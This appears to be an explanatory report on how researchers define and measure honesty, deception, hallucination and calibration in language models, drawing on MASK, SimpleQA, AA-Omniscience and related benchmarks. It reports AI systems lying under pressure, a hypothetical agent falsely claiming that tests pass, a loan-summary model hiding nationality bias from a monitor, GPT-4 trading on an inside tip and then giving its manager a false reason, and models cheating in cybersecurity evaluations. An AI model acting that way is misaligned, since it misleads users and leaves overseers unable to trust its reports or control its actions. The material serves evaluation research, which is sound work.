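Under the traditional definition in James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), you lie when you tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, but he has not deceived the interrogators about where the comrade is, because a person is deceived only if they end up with a false belief.

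The model that believes "Lyon" and says "Paris" is in the same position as the prisoner. If it intends the user to believe the answer, it has lied without deceiving the user about France, though it may have deceived the user about what it thinks. Grey and Segerie do call this deception, because they define deception as intentionally producing outputs that differ from the model's internal state when this brings some advantage. An evaluator using their definition has to examine the model, while one using Mahon's also has to find out what the user came to believe.

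Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without reference to belief, as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Suppose a developer trains a sales chatbot only on how much it sells, and the chatbot learns to tell customers that a leaky tent is waterproof. That claim is a lie under this definition even if nobody can establish what the chatbot believes. "Paris" does not meet the definition because it is true.

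A person can deceive with a true statement, or without saying anything. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Some philosophers count letting a person keep a false belief as deception, while others argue that hiding a newspaper story from someone only leaves them ignorant. An evaluator therefore has to ask what a user would reasonably conclude from the agent's report of 37 passing tests. Evans and colleagues suggest questioning the system further, for example by asking whether a trusted third party would call its statement misleading. This works only if the system answers the follow-up question truthfully.

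### Defining deception through cause and effect

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a purely behavioural definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* falsely believes the proposition, and *S* does not believe it.

Belief and intention can also be defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing what it does, so that it would be willing to choose something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

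Their example is a game in which *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. *T* can't see which, but sees whether *S* defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. *S* gets 2 points if *T* doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. A weak *S* therefore gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends.

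*T* then holds back, as it would if it had seen that *S* was strong. If *T* were certain not to attack, a weak *S* would retreat and collect 3 points, so *S* defends in order to prevent the attack. All three conditions hold, so *S* has deceived *T*.

The definition gives a precise answer without examining either agent's internals, but it uses a broad notion of belief. *S* defends whether it is strong or weak, so *T* learns nothing from seeing it defend. *T* may know that *S* has a 10 percent chance of being weak and sensibly decide not to attack, yet *T* still counts as deceived whenever *S* is weak. Someone who thinks a victim of deception must be more than 90 percent sure of the false belief would reject that result.

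The definitions treat the model that believes "Lyon" and says "Paris" as follows:

| Definition | Must the statement be false? | Must the listener be misled? | Verdict on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahon, lying | No | No, but the speaker must intend the listener to believe the statement | A lie, if the model has that intention |
| Mahon, deceiving | No | Yes | Not deception about the capital |
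| Evans and colleagues, AI "lie" | Yes | No | Not a lie |
| Sahbane and colleagues, deception | No | Yes | Not deception about the capital |
| Grey and Segerie, deception | No | No | Deception |

### Three meanings of hallucination

Grey and Segerie use "hallucination" inconsistently. They call it the inverse of truthfulness and say it occurs when a model accurately conveys a faulty internal representation. But they also list a model that is "deceptive and hallucinating" at once. A model that accurately conveys its internal representation is honest, so by their explanation it can't be hallucinating and deceptive about the same thing.

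The trouble comes from three possible meanings of the word, which classify the same answers differently:

| Belief | Statement | An untrue statement | A faithful report of a false belief | A false belief, whatever the model says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" | No | No | No |
| Lyon | "Lyon" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | "Lyon" | Yes | No | No |
| Lyon | "Marseille" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lyon | "Paris" | No | No | Yes |

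Only the last meaning fits all the combinations that Grey and Segerie list, because they describe the third row as deception without hallucination and the fourth as both. Oddly, this meaning allows a model to hallucinate while saying something true, as in the fifth row. "Deluded", the opposite of Evans and colleagues' "undeluded", would be a clearer word for a false belief.

None of the three meanings describes an invented book title well. Calling the title untrue doesn't distinguish it from a lie, and the model may have no belief about the book to report. Hallucination, as defined here, includes such inventions but excludes lies.

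A model's published hallucination rate can depend on how hallucination is defined. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are false. Twelve report false beliefs, 3 are inventions with no belief behind them, and 5 are lies, which contradict what the model believes and are meant to mislead. The hallucination rate is 20 percent if every false answer counts, 12 percent if only faithful reports of false beliefs count, and 15 percent under the definition used here, which includes false beliefs and inventions but not lies. Benchmarks of factual error mostly compare answers with an answer key, so they can't separate the 5 lies from the other 15 errors.

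### Whether language models have beliefs

These definitions of honesty assume that a model has beliefs. On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many other accounts of belief also allow language agents to have beliefs, although a theory that requires a human-like internal makeup may not.

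Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models' beliefs predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked each model 16 separate questions. Three were different ways of asking how likely something was, such as that a player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to vote the player out.

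They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of a yes had to follow

ln[*P*(yes) / (1 − *P*(yes))] = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)],

with *b*ⱼ above zero, so that a stronger belief always made a yes more likely. If a model's answers had no common source, no value of *z* would predict them well.

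Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

Some prompts described the same decision in different words. For example, one prompt offered a bet that wins 2 points if a player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise, which is worth taking, on average, when the probability is above one-third. Another told the model to act when the probability was above one-third. The confidence at which weaker models acted was often higher for the bet than for the direct instruction. The strongest model showed little difference.

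These results support the working definition of belief for capable models. But each task was a single decision about an unknown yes-or-no fact, and none gave the models a reason to mislead anyone. The study therefore doesn't show that a belief stays the same when a prompt rewards a lie. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

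Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind are more doubtful. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that at worst there may be no fact of the matter, partly because a prompt can appear to change what a model believes. Suppose a model is told that it is 2040 and that the French parliament has moved to Lyon. If it then names Lyon as the capital, it contradicts its answer in a neutral conversation, but it may be honestly reporting a new belief or playing along with what it takes to be fiction.

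Sycophancy raises the same problem. Grey and Segerie classify it as a form of deception aimed at gaining the user's approval, but a model that agrees with a user may have changed its estimate rather than hidden it. The shifts that Phan and colleagues measured after users stated an opinion don't show which happened.

### What the dispute means for measurement

If consistent answers are good evidence of belief, evaluators can measure honesty by asking a question neutrally several times, asking it again under pressure to lie, and comparing the answers. Ren and colleagues take this approach in the MASK benchmark, and record "no belief" when a model's neutral answers disagree. Evaluators should not count these items as lies, because they have found no consistent belief for the model's answer under pressure to contradict.

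The neutral question can be simple for a strong model. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, one numerical probability from the best models had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all their other answers together. For weak models, the answer to one question was much less predictive.

Where evaluators ask a model about its beliefs also matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A belief a model reports in a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one it holds 20 pages into a task. Asking within the task avoids this problem, but a model that is lying during the task may also lie when asked.

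A consistency measure can also fail to detect a model that has come to believe what it is rewarded for saying, which Evans and colleagues call *strategic delusion*. If training leads the sales chatbot to call the leaky tent waterproof even when nobody is buying, its answers will be consistent and it will pass as honest. Evaluators should therefore measure accuracy as well as honesty.

Evaluators who are sceptical about attributing beliefs to AI systems can measure truthfulness instead, as Evans and colleagues recommend for public standards. Their proposed standard prohibits *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard also covers systems made of many parts, just as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false.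 However, a truthfulness score combines knowledge and honesty, so developers can't tell from it which one to improve.

Consistent answers seem to be good enough evidence of belief for comparing capable models on plain factual questions. Labelling a single conversation as a lie requires much stronger evidence, because one mistaken guess about the model's belief makes the label wrong. Building a lie detector requires many such labels.

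### Whether language models have intentions

Deception also requires a purpose, and misleading behaviour can occur without one. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals to show the difference. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to give the opponent a false belief, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled. Only the poker player's behaviour is the strategic deception that Smith and colleagues want to detect.

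Behaviour that looks strategic may be much simpler. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model probably has no goal about what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

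Evaluators can test whether a false statement serves a purpose by using control conditions, as in CheatBench's photograph task. Here, the controls change what the false statement would achieve. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that all tests pass in 40 of 100 runs where the user will reject faulty work. If false reports fall to 8 in 100 when the user promises to accept the work either way, the agent probably made most of the original ones to get its work accepted. In a third set of runs, the user says they have already read the test results. If the agent still makes about 40 false reports, it is probably following a habit, since the reports can no longer deceive the user. If it makes almost none, its behaviour depends on what the user can be led to believe, as the poker player's does.

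Even that would not be scheming. Grey and Segerie use the term only for a deceptive model that understands its situation and has long-term plans. An agent that hides failing tests just to finish today's job is deceptive but not scheming. It would be scheming if it hid them so that its developer would release it and it could then pursue other goals.

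## Measuring factual accuracy, hallucination and calibration

Evaluators can count a model's factual errors by comparing its statements with the facts or with a source text, without deciding what it believes or intends. The hardest decision is how to score "I don't know", because the choice can change which of two models looks more reliable.

### Setting up a factual test

Evaluators begin with questions that have settled answers, such as the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, limits the test to short questions with a single answer because a long reply may contain dozens of claims. The paper leaves open whether models that get short facts right also do so in long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), which presents another hallucination benchmark, SimpleQA's answers must also be supported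 by evidence and stay the same over time. "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" would not qualify because its answer changes, unless the question specified a date such as 1 January 2000.

Evaluators must next decide what a model should do when it is unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models get no search engine or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model assigns each response one of four grades. For a question asking for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

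If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and *N* is their total, the benchmark reports

- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

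To measure calibration, evaluators also ask the model how likely each answer is to be correct.

For tasks based on a document, evaluators check claims against the document instead of the world. If a model summarises a lease in 20 statements, the lease might support 18, contradict one and not address the last. That last statement counts as unsupported even if it is true. Evaluators can report that 10 percent of the statements failed, or fail the whole summary.

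### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. A question might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues expected this if models learn false answers by imitating human text, because a model that imitates the text better will also reproduce popular myths more faithfully.

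The relationship with size later reversed. Ren and colleagues compared chat models in 2024 and found that more capable ones tended to score higher. A likely reason is *post-training*, the further training that turns a text-imitating model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning models for something other than imitation was more promising than building larger ones. The questions have also been public since 2021, so some later models may have learned the answers.

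TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating popular errors. It is a weak measure of other factual mistakes, because a model could reject every myth in the benchmark and still invent book titles. It also does not measure honesty, because it does not check whether the model believes its answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them from other examples. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at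 least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, which rests on the idea that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably did not appear at all.

Post-training could teach a model to avoid these errors by saying that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. A right-or-wrong benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so a model that guesses when it is unsure gets a higher score on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed were graded this way. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three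 attempts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, adds an experiment in which four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28 to 9 percent of the questions, but also cut its correct answers from 71 to 61 percent. The other three models also lost accuracy. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would therefore reject this method, even though it removed two-thirds of Gemini's errors.

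### The threshold rule

Benchmarks can remove the reward for guessing by subtracting points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being correct, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

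Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means when *q* is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A guess that is 60 percent likely to be right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent, the guess scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

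The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do in a given use. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry may do far more harm than one about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*, and to test models at several thresholds. The Omniscience Index deducts 1 point for an error, but its prompt does not tell the model about this penalty.

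A penalty for wrong answers can also overrate models that decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 on their index and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested, though every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions. They suggest a penalty of half a point as an alternative, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one-third.

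Some benchmarks instead use F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses it with 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA, cleaned to address wrong answers, repetition and an uneven choice of topics. With *c* correct answers from *n* attempts on *N* questions, F1 equals 2*c*/(*N* + *n*). A guess with probability *q* of being correct adds 2*q* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever *q* is more than half the current F1. F1 therefore discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be correct. The best model in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 55.6 percent, so it would have gained from any guess it was more than about 28 percent sure of.

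### Two models that change places

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the scoring rule matters:

| Prompt and scoring | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned, errors cost nothing | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Scoring not mentioned, errors cost 1 point | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Scoring not mentioned, errors cost 3 points (calculated from the rows above) | −0.83 | −0.53 |
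| Prompt states a rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty | 0.18 | 0.14 |

GPT-5 answered 49 percent of the questions correctly and about 44 percent incorrectly, and declined 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37 percent correctly and 30 percent incorrectly, and declined 33 percent. GPT-5 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, Opus scores slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. With a 3-point penalty, Opus scores much higher.

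When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5 regained the lead. It had been able to withhold many of its bad answers but didn't do so by default. The first three rows matter more when choosing a model for the general public, since users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. A company that writes its own prompts may care more about the last row. The comparison is rough because Kalai and colleagues ran each model at its default settings and did not equalise costs.

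### Calibration error and the Brier score

A calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. To measure this, evaluators sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, as in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

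Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*. The *Brier score* skips the bins. It takes the stated probability *f* for each answer, sets *o* to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and averages (*f* − *o*)². Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A reports 90 percent confidence in five answers, four of them right, and 60 percent confidence in the other five, two of them right. Model B reports 60 percent confidence in every answer.

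- Model A's calibration error is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225.
- Model B's calibration error is 0, because it is right exactly 60 percent of the time. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model A is overconfident, but its confidence is more informative and its Brier score is better. Evaluators call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination* and often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an AUROC of 0.71, while Model B's is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

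All these measures depend on accurate grading. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adjusted two models' stated probabilities using automatic grading that requires an answer to match the key. On 141 held-out answers, the adjusted probabilities scored better under automatic grading, but the original ones scored better under human grading. The adjustments had made the models withhold too many answers. A further test found a smaller difference in the same direction.

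### Objections to answering or abstaining

The threshold rule assumes that a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can do this well enough. Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5 percent by abstaining, it has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28 percent, and it falls below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

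Some researchers would rather have models express their doubts, and would count only confident errors as hallucinations. A model might say "possibly Carl Ginet, but I'm not sure", meaning that it could well give a different answer if asked again. Current benchmarks often give no credit for hedged answers like this. For example, the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a reply that says the model does not know, then names Ginet, the right answer, as one of two possibilities, and they class that reply as not attempted.

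This is a good argument against treating abstention as the only alternative to a confident answer, and Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories are deliberately simple. But hedging doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong, as Yona and colleagues accept. Graders also need a way to score hedges, or a model could avoid being marked wrong by hedging every answer. One option is to ask for a probability with each answer and use the Brier score, which penalises both false confidence and needless doubt.

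Telling models the penalty for errors may not be enough either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed stable as the penalty rose, which is sensible because a penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be right. But the models abstained less often than their stated confidence implied they should. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more at higher thresholds, yet all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Developers can try to train models directly to abstain when they should, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for this, after an earlier one failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

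*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but do not separate them experimentally. Their SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors, but not how much less models would hallucinate if every benchmark changed its scoring.

### Results in 2026

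Leading models now answer most AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but they differ greatly in how they handle the rest. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the version current in November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (formerly called the index), at 54 compared with Fable's 46. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Carbon answered fewer correctly, about 59 percent, but only about 5 percent wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but missed the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

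In the spring, the most accurate model on the original questions again had a lower index than a less accurate one. Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57 percent, with an index of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an index of 33 and, according to an earlier Artificial Analysis update, an accuracy of 55 percent. Both indexes were far above the best from November 2025, which was 4.8. The autumn scores are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Contamination does not seem to explain the high scores, since the 86 models tested at its launch did almost equally well on public and private questions.

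A model's factual knowledge and its ability to recognize when not to answer are partly separate. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39 percent of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26 percent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, gives an example of why this can happen. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply respond that it doesn't have any when asked a question in the language.

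Tests based on source documents have also begun to penalise invention more heavily. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, gives agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Its latest version checks each document an agent produces against the source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This suits legal work, where one invented clause can make a contract unusable, but a document with one invention scores the same as one with ten. Evaluators who want to know how often a model invents things still need to count individual claims.

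## Measuring honesty and deception

If a legal agent cites a clause that is not in the contract, the source files show that the agent was wrong but not whether it was lying. To find out, evaluators compare what it says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

### How MASK works

MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, applies this procedure to 1,500 examples. The researchers keep 500 of them private, so that they can tell if a developer has fitted a model to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. (It was 11.4 percent.) Ren and colleagues test a model in four steps:

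1. Give the model a *pressure prompt*, written by a person, in which honesty conflicts with some other aim. For example, the model might be press officer to a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty.
2. Ask the model about the same proposition three times without any pressure. If the answer is yes or no, ask two further questions that approach it indirectly.
3. Have a judge model read each reply and extract the answer it commits to. "Some people say" commits to nothing, while "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
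4. Compare the extracted answers by computer. Ren and colleagues found judge models unreliable when they asked them to make this comparison directly.

For the poverty example, the possible results include these:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | MASK's label |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 5 percent | Above 5 percent | Honest |
| Always above 5 percent | Below 5 percent | Lie |
| Always above 5 percent | "Estimates differ" | Evasive |
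| Always below 5 percent | Below 5 percent | Honest, but inaccurate |
| Sometimes above, sometimes below | Either | No belief |

There are six kinds of pressure prompt. One puts the model in a role where a well-known fact is awkward. Another gives it private facts and a reason to tell the user something different. The evaluation doesn't need neutral questions about these private facts, because the prompt states them. The other four push the model to stand by a falsehood it has already told, supply false statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

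Ren and colleagues checked the procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. MASK counts only false statements as lies, so a press officer who misled people by discussing employment and never mentioning poverty would not count as lying.

### What the headline score hides

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the lie rate ran from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. MASK's honesty score is 100 minus the lie rate, so Claude scored 73.4. It would be easy to conclude that Claude told the truth under pressure about three-quarters of the time, but it was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the examples. The last two columns below follow from Ren and colleagues' full results:

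| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

(The text of the paper says that no model was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, but the full results give Claude 47.6.)

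Claude and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same honesty score, but Claude was explicitly honest more than twice as often. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score, 86.9, mainly because it rarely combined a consistent belief with a clear answer. It lied in about half of the cases where it did.

Whether evasion is acceptable depends on the job. A press officer who won't discuss a poverty figure doesn't deceive anyone about it, but if a drug company's chatbot won't discuss a recall, a customer may keep taking contaminated tablets. Evaluators should therefore separately report lies, honest answers, evasions and cases where the model has no belief.

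A single run per prompt also doesn't show how lies are distributed across prompts. In a stricter version of the test, Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying on a prompt if it lied in any of the ten runs. Claude's lying rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 percent. If Claude had an independent 26.6 percent chance of lying in each run, the rate would have been about 95 percent, so it must have lied repeatedly on some prompts and seldom or never on others.

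Missing beliefs also complicate the benchmark's best-known result. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). But small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, which keeps their honesty scores higher. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples where a model had no belief, the honesty correlation stayed negative but weakened, and on the ten-run version it disappeared. The results are good evidence that larger models were not more honest, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

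### Whether pressure prompts ask for falsehoods

A user who tells a model to write a misleading speech knows the speech will be misleading, so the model is not obviously lying to that user by writing it. If MASK's prompts amount to such instructions, its lie rates partly measure obedience.

Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their prompts were not allowed to tell the model to "lie" or "fabricate", and they avoid obvious fiction, trivial falsehoods, and false claims presented as new evidence, which might change the model's belief instead of leading the model to hide it. In many examples, the people who might be deceived are a later audience, such as voters. However, the researchers built the intention to mislead into the situations and did not check for it separately. One of the six kinds of prompt also asks for misinformation.

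Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) reused MASK's prompts in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* and were less sure of the labels on the requests for disinformation and for continuations. A model that continues an essay claiming that birds aren't real probably doesn't believe the claim, but it may be playing a character rather than asserting anything. Removing these prompts would probably not change MASK's overall results much, since none of the six kinds of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies.

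Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its answers afterwards, with wording meant to take it out of its role. In cases where it had given a clear answer, its replies matched the benchmark's "lie" or "honest" labels 83.6 percent of the time. This suggests that the model could usually tell that its statement was false, but it doesn't show whether the model had been lying or acting, because an actor also knows that the lines are false.

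Another experiment placed a developer's instruction to be honest before the pressure prompt. This raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by about 12 and 9 percent, so some of the lying depended on what the models took their instructions to be. MASK's lie rate is best read as how often a model states something it believes is false when its role calls for it. A company that plans to assign a model a role and deploy it to customers has good reason to care about that rate, but it should look mainly at the examples in which the user is misled.

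### Testing for sycophancy

Sycophancy tests put milder pressure on a model by telling it the user's opinion, and they often count the answers that change to match. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, lie rates stayed below about 32 percent on such tests but exceeded 76 percent for every model on tests that gave it a reason to hide an ability.

Counting every changed answer as sycophancy overstates it, because models change some answers at random. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding a user's opinion moved some answers towards the opinion and others away from it. Evaluators can correct for this by also repeating each question with no opinion attached, as a control. If 30 of 200 answers switch to the user's wrong view, and 12 switch to the same wrong answer in the control, the opinion accounts for about 18 switches, or 9 percent of the questions.

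Even those 18 might not be lies, because the model may have revised its belief or been too unsure to hold one. An indirect question can help show whether it hid a belief. Suppose a model answers a neutral question by saying that a bridge can carry 12 tonnes, then agrees with a user who says 20. The evaluator can ask it, in the same conversation, to plan a route for a 15-tonne lorry. If the route avoids the bridge, the model is probably still relying on the lower figure and has misreported it to the user.

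Hopkins and colleagues also tested "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own. When a stronger model reviewed the original labels for this test, 46 percent were unstable. Developers who report a sycophancy rate should therefore state whether it counts changed answers or confirmed contradictions of belief.

### Comparing an agent's report with its log

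Some of an agent's statements are easier to check for honesty because its log records every command it ran. Evaluators can compare a statement such as "I did not open that file" with the log, without first establishing what the agent believes about the outside world.

In an influential early experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulated company. It received an inside tip about a coming merger, traded on it although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The false explanation was an act of deception separate from the trade itself, since GPT-4 could have broken the rule and admitted it.

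AISI made the same kind of comparison with recent models in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system, within stated limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. No prompt encouraged cheating. A judge model read the full record of each run's reasoning and actions, and AISI checked the judge against examples of cheating that people had identified. The rates are lower bounds because the judge may still have missed cases.

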